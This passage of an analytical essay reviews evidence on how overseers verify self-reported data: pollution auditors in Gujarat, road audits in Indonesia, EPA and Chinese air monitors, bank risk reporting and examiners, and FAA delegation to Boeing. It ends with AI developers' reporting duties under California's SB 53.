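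Donors also tolerate weak checks when a strict one might endanger a partnership they need. From 1985, American law made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. While the Soviet army was in Afghanistan and the CIA needed Pakistan's intelligence service, ISI, presidents signed the certification, although American officials had growing evidence of a weapons programme. By October 1990, Pakistan's programme had advanced, but the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before and the United States was freer to object. President George H. W. Bush declined to sign, and most aid stopped.

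Dependence also makes a threat to withhold weapons less believable. In March 2025 the United States paused aid to Ukraine for eight days, for political reasons unrelated to inventories. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reported the US European Command's view that the pause had hurt Ukraine's forces in the field and weakened its position in peace talks.

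## Field experiments and independent measurements of reported data

A factory's chimney is usually still smoking a week after an auditor has measured it, so a second team can measure it again and compare the two figures. This kind of check is impossible for a missile that Ukraine has already fired. Economists have used such comparisons to find out how often auditors and officials misreport. In experiments in India and Indonesia, they also changed the rules for randomly chosen plants or villages to see whether this made people more honest.

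### Auditors in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the regulator's inspections weren't working and required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit as well. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's water and smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

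The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

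Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

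- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced backchecks of 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
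- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors knew from the start that backchecks might happen, but in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also measured a sample of the plants under the old rules, without warning those plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' figures with the engineers' measurements in both groups.

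### Readings just under the limit

The clearest results are for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows the share of readings between 75 and 100 per cent of that limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Backcheck readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Bunching of this kind could occur without anyone lying, if plants cleaned their smoke just enough to pass or the government set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the backcheck readings would have bunched in the same place. Instead, under the old rules, 59 per cent of backcheck readings were over the limit, compared with 7 per cent of auditors' readings. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a figure has no reason to make a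 plant look especially clean, because a reading slightly under the limit passes and attracts little attention.

Under the old rules, 56 per cent of backcheck readings across all pollutants were within the limit, but auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, reducing false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just under the limit than the engineers found.

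Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. This is good evidence that the auditors' incentives caused much of the false reporting, and it counts against the idea that the new rules simply attracted more honest firms.

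### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. If the overseer pays auditors more but never checks their work, they can pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If she adds backchecks but still lets plants choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. If she assigns auditors but sets the fee below the cost of sampling, auditors still have a reason to skip the samples. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

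Under the new rules, the pollution that auditors reported fell through the first year, then jumped when accuracy pay began. Reports under the old rules showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but all auditors under the new rules received it at once, so something else that changed for them then could be responsible. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improved accuracy. When the engineers began visiting plants that were under the old rules, auditors whose clients they had recently checked became more accurate at other such plants.

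The experiment provides no similar evidence about central payment or random assignment. For payment, Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency appeared to have more business at stake. This supports the suspicion that who pays matters, but an overseer who adopted central payment alone could not expect the 80 per cent reduction seen in Gujarat.

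### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also very high.

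The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The owner of a plant at 1.2 times the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10 per cent of the time when its own inspectors found a reading slightly over the limit, but more than 70 per cent of the time when they found one more than ten times the limit.

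Backchecks also cannot test a report that a plant never submits. In each year of the experiment, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no audit. Some had closed or said that the rules did not apply to them, but the results suggest that, under the old rules, the plants that did not file included especially dirty ones. The new rules did not significantly change how many plants filed.

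The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the engineers who made the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors, and that two years might be too short to reveal this.

### More inspections, chosen at random

The same four economists ran a second, concurrent experiment in Gujarat on the regulator's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than before.

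In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect the plants assigned extra visits and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit, which received most of its costly penalties.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received less than one. Using a model fitted to the data, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

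These results qualify the theoretical case for random checks. A random visit is hard to predict, but it often goes to a plant that the regulator would not punish anyway. However, an overseer who visits only the plants she suspects will learn little about the ones she has wrongly trusted. She could reasonably send most of her inspectors where she expects trouble and the rest to a random sample of plants to test her expectations.

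### Village roads in Indonesia

In 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java were about to surface dirt roads with money from a national development programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, and a village ordinarily had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, chose 283 of the villages at random and told them before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

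Village officials had to account for all the money, so anyone who stole some had to report it as spending, such as on gravel that never arrived. To find the missing money, Olken sent engineers to estimate what each road had really cost. They dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, in every road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Some sand blows away on any building site, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

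About 28 per cent of the road spending was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with 19 per cent in villages that were. Most of Olken's estimates put the reduction at eight or nine percentage points, though one puts it at about five, which could be due to chance. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those whose auditors came only after the engineers had finished. So the threat of an audit, rather than anything the auditors corrected, seems to have reduced the losses.

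Almost all the missing money came from inflated quantities. Officials reported prices accurately, perhaps because anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, whereas measuring how much gravel is in a road means digging it up. The audits may also have encouraged favouritism in hiring, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken found some signs that officials were favouring their families, but could not rule out that they hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

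Nearly a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain. Auditors found some fault in 90 per cent of villages, but mostly poor procedure, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which does not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, however, audits reduced missing spending to about 6 per cent. A head facing an election had more to lose if auditors embarrassed him in public.

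Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking. In some villages, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in others it added an anonymous comment form. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, but missing spending fell by about two or three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials, which accounted for most of the cost. A labourer who attends a meeting may recover his own pay, but missing gravel costs each villager only a little, so few have much reason to pursue it. Comment forms reduced losses only when schools distributed them, because village leaders could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

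Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's data in *Monitoring Corruption: Can Top-down Monitoring Crowd-Out Grassroots Participation?* and found that villagers' participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Villagers who knew auditors were coming may have left the work to them. Olken's weak average effect would then combine a strong effect in unaudited villages with no effect in audited ones. But each combination of treatments covered only about a hundred villages, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the finding.

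### Clean air on the days that count

A monitored party can also make accurate readings misleading. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors on the ground to judge whether counties meet its limits on airborne particles. In 1993, the agency estimated that a monitor would cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran every sixth day. Many ran every sixth day, on dates the EPA published before the year began.

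Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to check the air around monitors that recorded pollution only one day in six. The satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. That average gap is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and there was almost none when its air had recently been good.

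The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days is hard to explain innocently, since neither weather nor business follows a six-day calendar. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a six-day monitor was retired. Local governments may have contributed. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less on days when the monitors were running. The satellite passed only once a day and measured the whole column of air below it, so it could not replace the monitors, but nobody on the ground could influence its readings.

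According to Mitchell Williams' *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, the EPA's inspector general has also examined this "pollution gap". Daily monitoring would remove the problem, though Zou calculated that six-day schedules saved about $12 million a year across the country. Another remedy is to monitor on secret, random dates, but these would be harder to administer, and whoever operates the monitor would still have to know them.

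Someone who operates an air-quality monitor can also switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether US monitors stopped recording on days when local officials had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City recorded 33 per cent less often on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. This pattern is a good reason to investigate, but monitors that tend to break down in hot, polluted weather could also produce it.

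The party being overseen has less reason to withhold readings if the overseer treats missing ones as bad. In an interview with Resources, Zou described such a rule in the EPA's Acid Rain Program, which covers power plants. If a plant has too many gaps in its data, the EPA fills them with the highest value from the recent past. The rule puts Milgrom's "extreme skepticism" into practice. Zou said that plants in the programme report nearly all the required data, although that alone does not prove the rule is the cause.

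### Chinese monitors before and after automation

From about 2008 to 2012, Chinese cities reported their own counts of "Blue Sky Days". A 2014 study by Ghanem and Zhang, cited in a discussant's slides on *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, found that readings bunched at the cut-off, much as they did in Gujarat. The central government then built about 1,500 automated stations, which gave local officials fewer chances to alter the figures.

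In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared pollution readings from just before and after each city automated its monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had understated pollution by about a quarter. A new instrument can give different readings even without cheating, but in an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, which a change of equipment would not obviously explain. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, so the old figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

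After the Chinese government tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide, Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond in 2018 compared the levels that coal power plants reported from their own chimneys with satellite measurements. The two sources agreed least in the regions with the strictest limits, where plants had the most reason to understate their emissions.

Automation did not permanently remove the incentive to cheat. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studies the firms that maintain China's stations. These firms were assigned to cities in a way that was unrelated to any feature of the cities, which resembled the random assignment in Gujarat. But a city could still give its assigned firm other business, and recorded pollution dropped around the time the two signed such a contract. The reform led to more of these contracts where officials were still young enough for promotion,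 but not where they were 58 or older. An overseer who stops the monitored party from choosing its checker therefore also has to look for other payments between them.

### When a second measurement is not enough

The methods in these studies should work best where someone can repeat the measurement cheaply. Gravel stays in the road, so it can be measured again, and an engineer can resample a factory's waste water for a modest fee. But pollution varies from day to day, and a plant may have been cleaner on the day the auditor came, so one mismatch proves little. The researchers in Gujarat judged auditors on their average error over many readings, which is harder to attribute to chance.

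Backchecks are far less useful for rare failures. Suppose a safety system fails once in 10,000 uses. An honest auditor tests it 100 times and finds no failures, while a dishonest one tests nothing and reports the same result. A backcheck of another 100 uses will also find no failures 99 per cent of the time, so an overseer who pays auditors for matching the backcheck would pay both the same. The overseer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

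An overseer can sometimes test a checker by creating a fault herself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by David Rahman in which the overseer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the checker reports it. For example, an inspector who misses a deliberately disconnected alarm has probably not tested the alarms. This would show whether he is doing his job, but not how often the alarms fail when nobody has tampered with them.

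A second assessor with access to the same checkpoint can often repeat a test of an AI model cheaply, whoever pays for the work, and would probably catch a developer that had invented its results. But if neither assessor has seen a particular failure, their agreement is only weak evidence that the failure will not occur when millions of people use the model.

The Gujarat rules would also need changes in other industries. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor may need a long time to learn a company's books, so an overseer might assign auditors for several years instead of one. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor, so it is hard to say how well such assignments would last.

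Intentions are even harder to check, because nobody can measure them independently. An overseer can compare a manager's explanation with his emails or ask his colleagues, but the manager may just repeat his answer if interviewed again. Zou's satellite data showed that the air was cleaner on monitored days, but could not show whether any particular official had planned for it to be.

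## Inquiries into resident bank examiners and delegated aircraft certification

Overseers can use satellites and backchecks to test a reported figure, but these methods cannot show what managers knew when they reported it. To find that out, an overseer can place people inside the firm, where they can attend meetings and read internal papers. US bank regulators keep examiners in the offices of the largest banks, and Anthropic has compared its use of outside assessors to this practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its aircraft certification work.

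The most detailed accounts of both designs come from official inquiries into disasters, but a single inquiry can't show whether deferential oversight makes disaster more likely. Suppose half of all banks have deferential examiners. If deference has no effect on failure, an inquiry into a failed bank will still find deferential examiners half the time. If deference doubles the risk, it will find them two-thirds of the time. An inquiry's findings therefore need to be compared with evidence from banks that survived.

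### What examiners see at a bank

Examiners at a large bank read its internal risk reports, meet its managers often and compare it with other banks. If they find a weakness, they usually send the bank a confidential order to fix it. If the bank doesn't comply, they can move to public enforcement, fines or limits on growth. Smaller banks file quarterly reports, and examiners visit them every 12 or 18 months to check those reports and review their loans.

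Even resident examiners depend on the bank's own calculations. A bank's 99 per cent value-at-risk, for example, is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators use this figure to decide how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold against its trading, so a bank that reports a lower figure can hold less capital.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared the daily losses of 16 large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013 with the loss each bank had reported it would exceed on only 1% of trading days. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank's losses should exceed its reported figure an average of 0.63 times a quarter. This is true however risky the bank is, because a riskier bank should report a higher figure. The actual average was 0.09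 in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

The crisis surprised nearly everyone, so the jump alone does not prove dishonesty. Begley and colleagues therefore allowed for each bank's usual record and for conditions that affected all banks in each quarter. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, its losses exceeded its reported figure 1.17 more times during that quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank was understating its risk by about 20 per cent.

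The penalty for too many excess losses was a weak deterrent. Regulators set the capital requirement at 3 times a bank's reported figure, and raised the multiplier in steps to a maximum of 4 if the bank's losses exceeded that figure five or more times in a year. If the true figure is $100 million, an honest bank must hold $300 million. A bank that reports $80 million holds $240 million at first, and holds more than the honest bank only if its multiplier rises above 3.75. By then the crisis may be over and capital easier to raise.

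Begley and colleagues also looked at banks that already had enough excess losses to expect extra scrutiny, and so had less reason to avoid a few more. These banks had an average of 2.38 excess losses in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer past excesses. That fits deliberate understatement, but only 24 of the 445 observations came from banks expecting scrutiny, and a bank with a bad model would also keep having excess losses. The link with low capital is harder to explain as honest error.

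Supervisors can sometimes check one bank's figures against another's. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied loans that several banks had made jointly and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates. An examiner who sees only one bank's estimate could easily miss this difference. The comparison would not help if all the lenders understated the risk equally.

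### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision before the 2008 financial crisis. According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), he found that supervisors based inside major banks had lacked the initiative to act on what they saw. Examiners told him it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and their managers did not back them. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) reports that managers used consensus and repeated vetting to weaken findings. One supervisor described his experience as "regulatory capture".

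Capture is the drift of an overseer's judgement towards the interests of the party it oversees, and it can happen without a bribe. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* notes that, according to Beim's report, examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their jobs and often thought a non-confrontational style would help. Examiners who need bankers' help have a reason to avoid quarrelling with them, so the access that makes resident examiners useful can also make them easier to influence.

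Beim relied on interviews, and people looking back on a crisis may exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming. He also described two problems that need different remedies. Moving examiners to a new bank every few years might stop them from growing too close to a bank's managers, but it would not help an examiner whose superiors weaken her findings.

A later dispute involved Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right. Recordings are more reliable than memories of a meeting, though Segarra chose when to record.

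### Seeing a problem and acting on it

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw their money faster than it could pay them. The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank, mainly blamed the bank's directors and managers, but also found two faults in its own supervision. Supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them.

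The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In 2022 it changed the assumptions in its risk model, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller even though it still held the bonds. The supervisors' failure to see the problem began with the bank's own report, and they kept rating its handling of that risk as satisfactory.

Supervisors did see other weaknesses. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had lowered its management rating in August 2022 and begun drafting a stronger enforcement action, but they had still not issued it seven months later. More examiners or better data might have exposed the interest-rate risk sooner, but would not have sped up the enforcement action.

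In the review, the overseer was also reporting on itself. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* quotes Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, calling it a "self-assessment". Its admissions are fairly credible because they embarrassed the Fed. Barr risked less by also blaming weaker rules and a softer approach adopted before he took office, and his predecessor, Randal Quarles, disputed that part. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, separately concluded that regulators had identified problems at the bank but had not escalated them in time.

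### The same bank under two supervisors

Researchers can measure leniency more reliably when two supervisors examine the same bank. After a 1994 law, federal and state supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied these examinations from 1996 to 2010 in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013). Because the supervisors alternated on a schedule, a bank could not choose the gentler one, and neither supervisor should have systematically examined banks in worse condition.

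Each examination ended with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal supervisors made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to 3 or worse, and state supervisors made the rest. State supervisors made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap between federal and state supervisors was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where supervisors probably had the most discretion.

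The same bank also reported more overdue loans, lower profits and more capital while a federal supervisor was in charge. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners arrived. They were small, but they suggest that how candid a bank is about its bad loans depends partly on who will read its reports.

A harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found that more banks failed in states whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts, and that banks rated more leniently by the state were more likely to get into serious trouble later. This suggests that leniency delayed necessary corrections. But state supervisors were also more lenient where unemployment was high, and a weak local economy can cause a bank to fail regardless of who examines it.

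Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and trained staff better explained their leniency. A state official may hesitate to make a bank cut its lending when local businesses are struggling. This concern is reasonable, but acting on it benefits the bank's owners much as corruption would.

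### What more supervision achieves

Inquiries into failed banks can't show how many failures supervisors prevented. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) used the borders of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which date from 1913, to estimate the benefits of supervision. At the end of 2014, the largest banking company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would therefore be among the largest in St Louis but not in New York.

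Supervisors give more attention to the largest banks in their own district. Time records from 2006 to 2014 showed that these banks received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched them with similar banks in other districts that ranked lower by size there. The closely supervised banks had a 15 to 25 per cent lower share of bad loans in their lending, and their earnings were steadier. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours went with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings.

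A leading bank in a small district may have other advantages, such as loyal customers, that the matching could not fully remove. All three researchers worked for the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer, although the *Journal of Finance* published the study after outside review. Hirtle and colleagues also cite studies that found banks became riskier and less profitable after nearby supervisory offices closed.

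None of this evidence isolates the effect of having examiners permanently in a bank's offices. Agarwal and colleagues studied mostly small banks that examiners visited, and Hirtle and colleagues excluded the very largest banks because no others were similar enough for comparison. Still, their results make it hard to argue from the Beim report that close supervision is useless. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that its Board would cut its own supervision and regulation staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. The time records covered staff at the regional Reserve Banks, so they cannot show what effect the Board's cuts will have.

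### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

For decades, the FAA has used manufacturers' employees to check designs. It once appointed them individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and managed these employees, called authorized representatives, and the FAA supervised them as a unit. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit's members, who numbered about 1,500.

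Authorized representatives know the aircraft far better than a visitor would, but Boeing decides their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The 737 MAX tested this arrangement. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. According to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*, MCAS relied on only one such sensor. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, according to Shepardson (2020), *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

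The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced what the FAA had known:

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic | Boeing did not report the result |
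| June 2013 | Staff proposed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, since a new one might need more certification and training | Early briefings presented it as a modification for rare conditions |
| March 2016 | Engineers extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6 | Test pilots knew, but key certification engineers said they did not |
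| March 2016 | A senior pilot asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The official who agreed did not know about the change |

The simulator result mattered because, as Business Jet Traveler reported, federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2016, an authorized representative also raised concerns inside Boeing, including about repeated activation, but did not pass them to the FAA.

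The FAA did not examine MCAS closely because Boeing had described it as a minor modification. That description was more accurate in 2013 than after March 2016, when MCAS had become much more powerful. An overseer who uses an early description to decide what to examine therefore needs to hear about later changes and reconsider. Meanwhile, the FAA increased the number of certification plans it delegated to Boeing, from 28 of 87 at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

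Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee did not endorse it. But the nonpartisan inspector general also found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An international panel of aviation regulators found that information had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not work closely together. The FAA was therefore partly to blame for what its engineers did not know.

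In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA officials responsible for training. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that MCAS was dangerous. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal MAX crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed three months after the estimate.

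The estimate of 15 crashes made waiting seem tolerable. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, that would mean one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 350 were then in service, so the implied chance of another crash in the next year was below 4 per cent. The FAA had seen the danger but had probably underestimated it, because the analysts had assumed that nearly all pilots would respond correctly.

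In another case described in the House report, several FAA specialists objected that the MAX's rudder cables lacked enough protection from engine debris, and FAA managers accepted Boeing's position. Managers may overrule specialists for good reasons, but if they do it to please the manufacturer, giving the specialists better information won't help.

### Why the FAA still delegates

In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the delegated work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. New staff would need years to learn what Boeing's engineers know. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary supported delegation in January 2020. The FAA said its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

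The safety record gives that claim some support. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one passenger. But good pilots and maintenance also contributed to that record, and many of the aircraft were older designs. The FAA could delegate only routine work to Boeing and examine new or safety-critical systems itself.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including later changes to it, and requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf. The law also prohibits companies from interfering with these employees' work. A review panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

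A panel blew off a new Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, after Boeing workers had failed to reinstall the bolts that held it. That June, the FAA's head told senators that the agency's approach had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories, which brought its oversight closer to resident bank examination.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. It had earlier stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, but in September 2025 it began letting the company issue them in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors issue them in the other weeks. The FAA can now compare the faults found in its own weeks with those found in Boeing's, much as Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state ratings. But Boeing knows whose week it is and may be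 able to schedule its most doubtful aircraft in its own weeks.

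## What AI developers report, and how much outsiders can check

California, New York and the European Union let AI developers release a model without prior government approval, so officials and the public rely mainly on what developers publish or file. By contrast, the FAA had to certify the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it.

Besides system cards on particular models, developers issue three main kinds of document. A safety framework is a policy, set in advance, on how the company will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. In a risk report, the company assesses how dangerous its models are, which may include models that only its staff use, and whether its precautions are adequate. An incident notice is a report to a government, a victim or the public that something has gone wrong. Outsiders can sometimes repeat a test in a system card if the model is public. They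 have much less chance of checking a risk report on an unreleased model, and if a developer doesn't report an incident, they have no notice to check.

### California's reporting law

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the act, puts most duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

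| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published and justified within 30 days |
| Report on a new model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies |
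| Notice of a "critical safety incident" | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer has only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

SB 53 does not authorize anyone to inspect a developer. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident notices, but it has no right under the law to test a model or search a company's records. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they approach using outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator who later obtained it could compare the two versions.

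Under the law, employees are the main independent source of information about developers. If staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents tell the state's Attorney General that their employer has broken the law or is creating a catastrophic danger, the employer may not punish them. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' notices, but it can choose whether to review the public's reports.

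SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

That is a small sum for companies of this size. Suppose a developer gains $10 million by hiding a bad test result, and would lose the gain and pay $1 million if caught. By the formula for the inspection game, the chance of catching the developer would have to be at least 10/11, about 91 per cent, to deter it. If it could keep the gain, even certain detection would not make the fine a deterrent. Damage to its reputation might be a stronger deterrent, but that also depends on someone finding out.

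### Holding developers to their own promises

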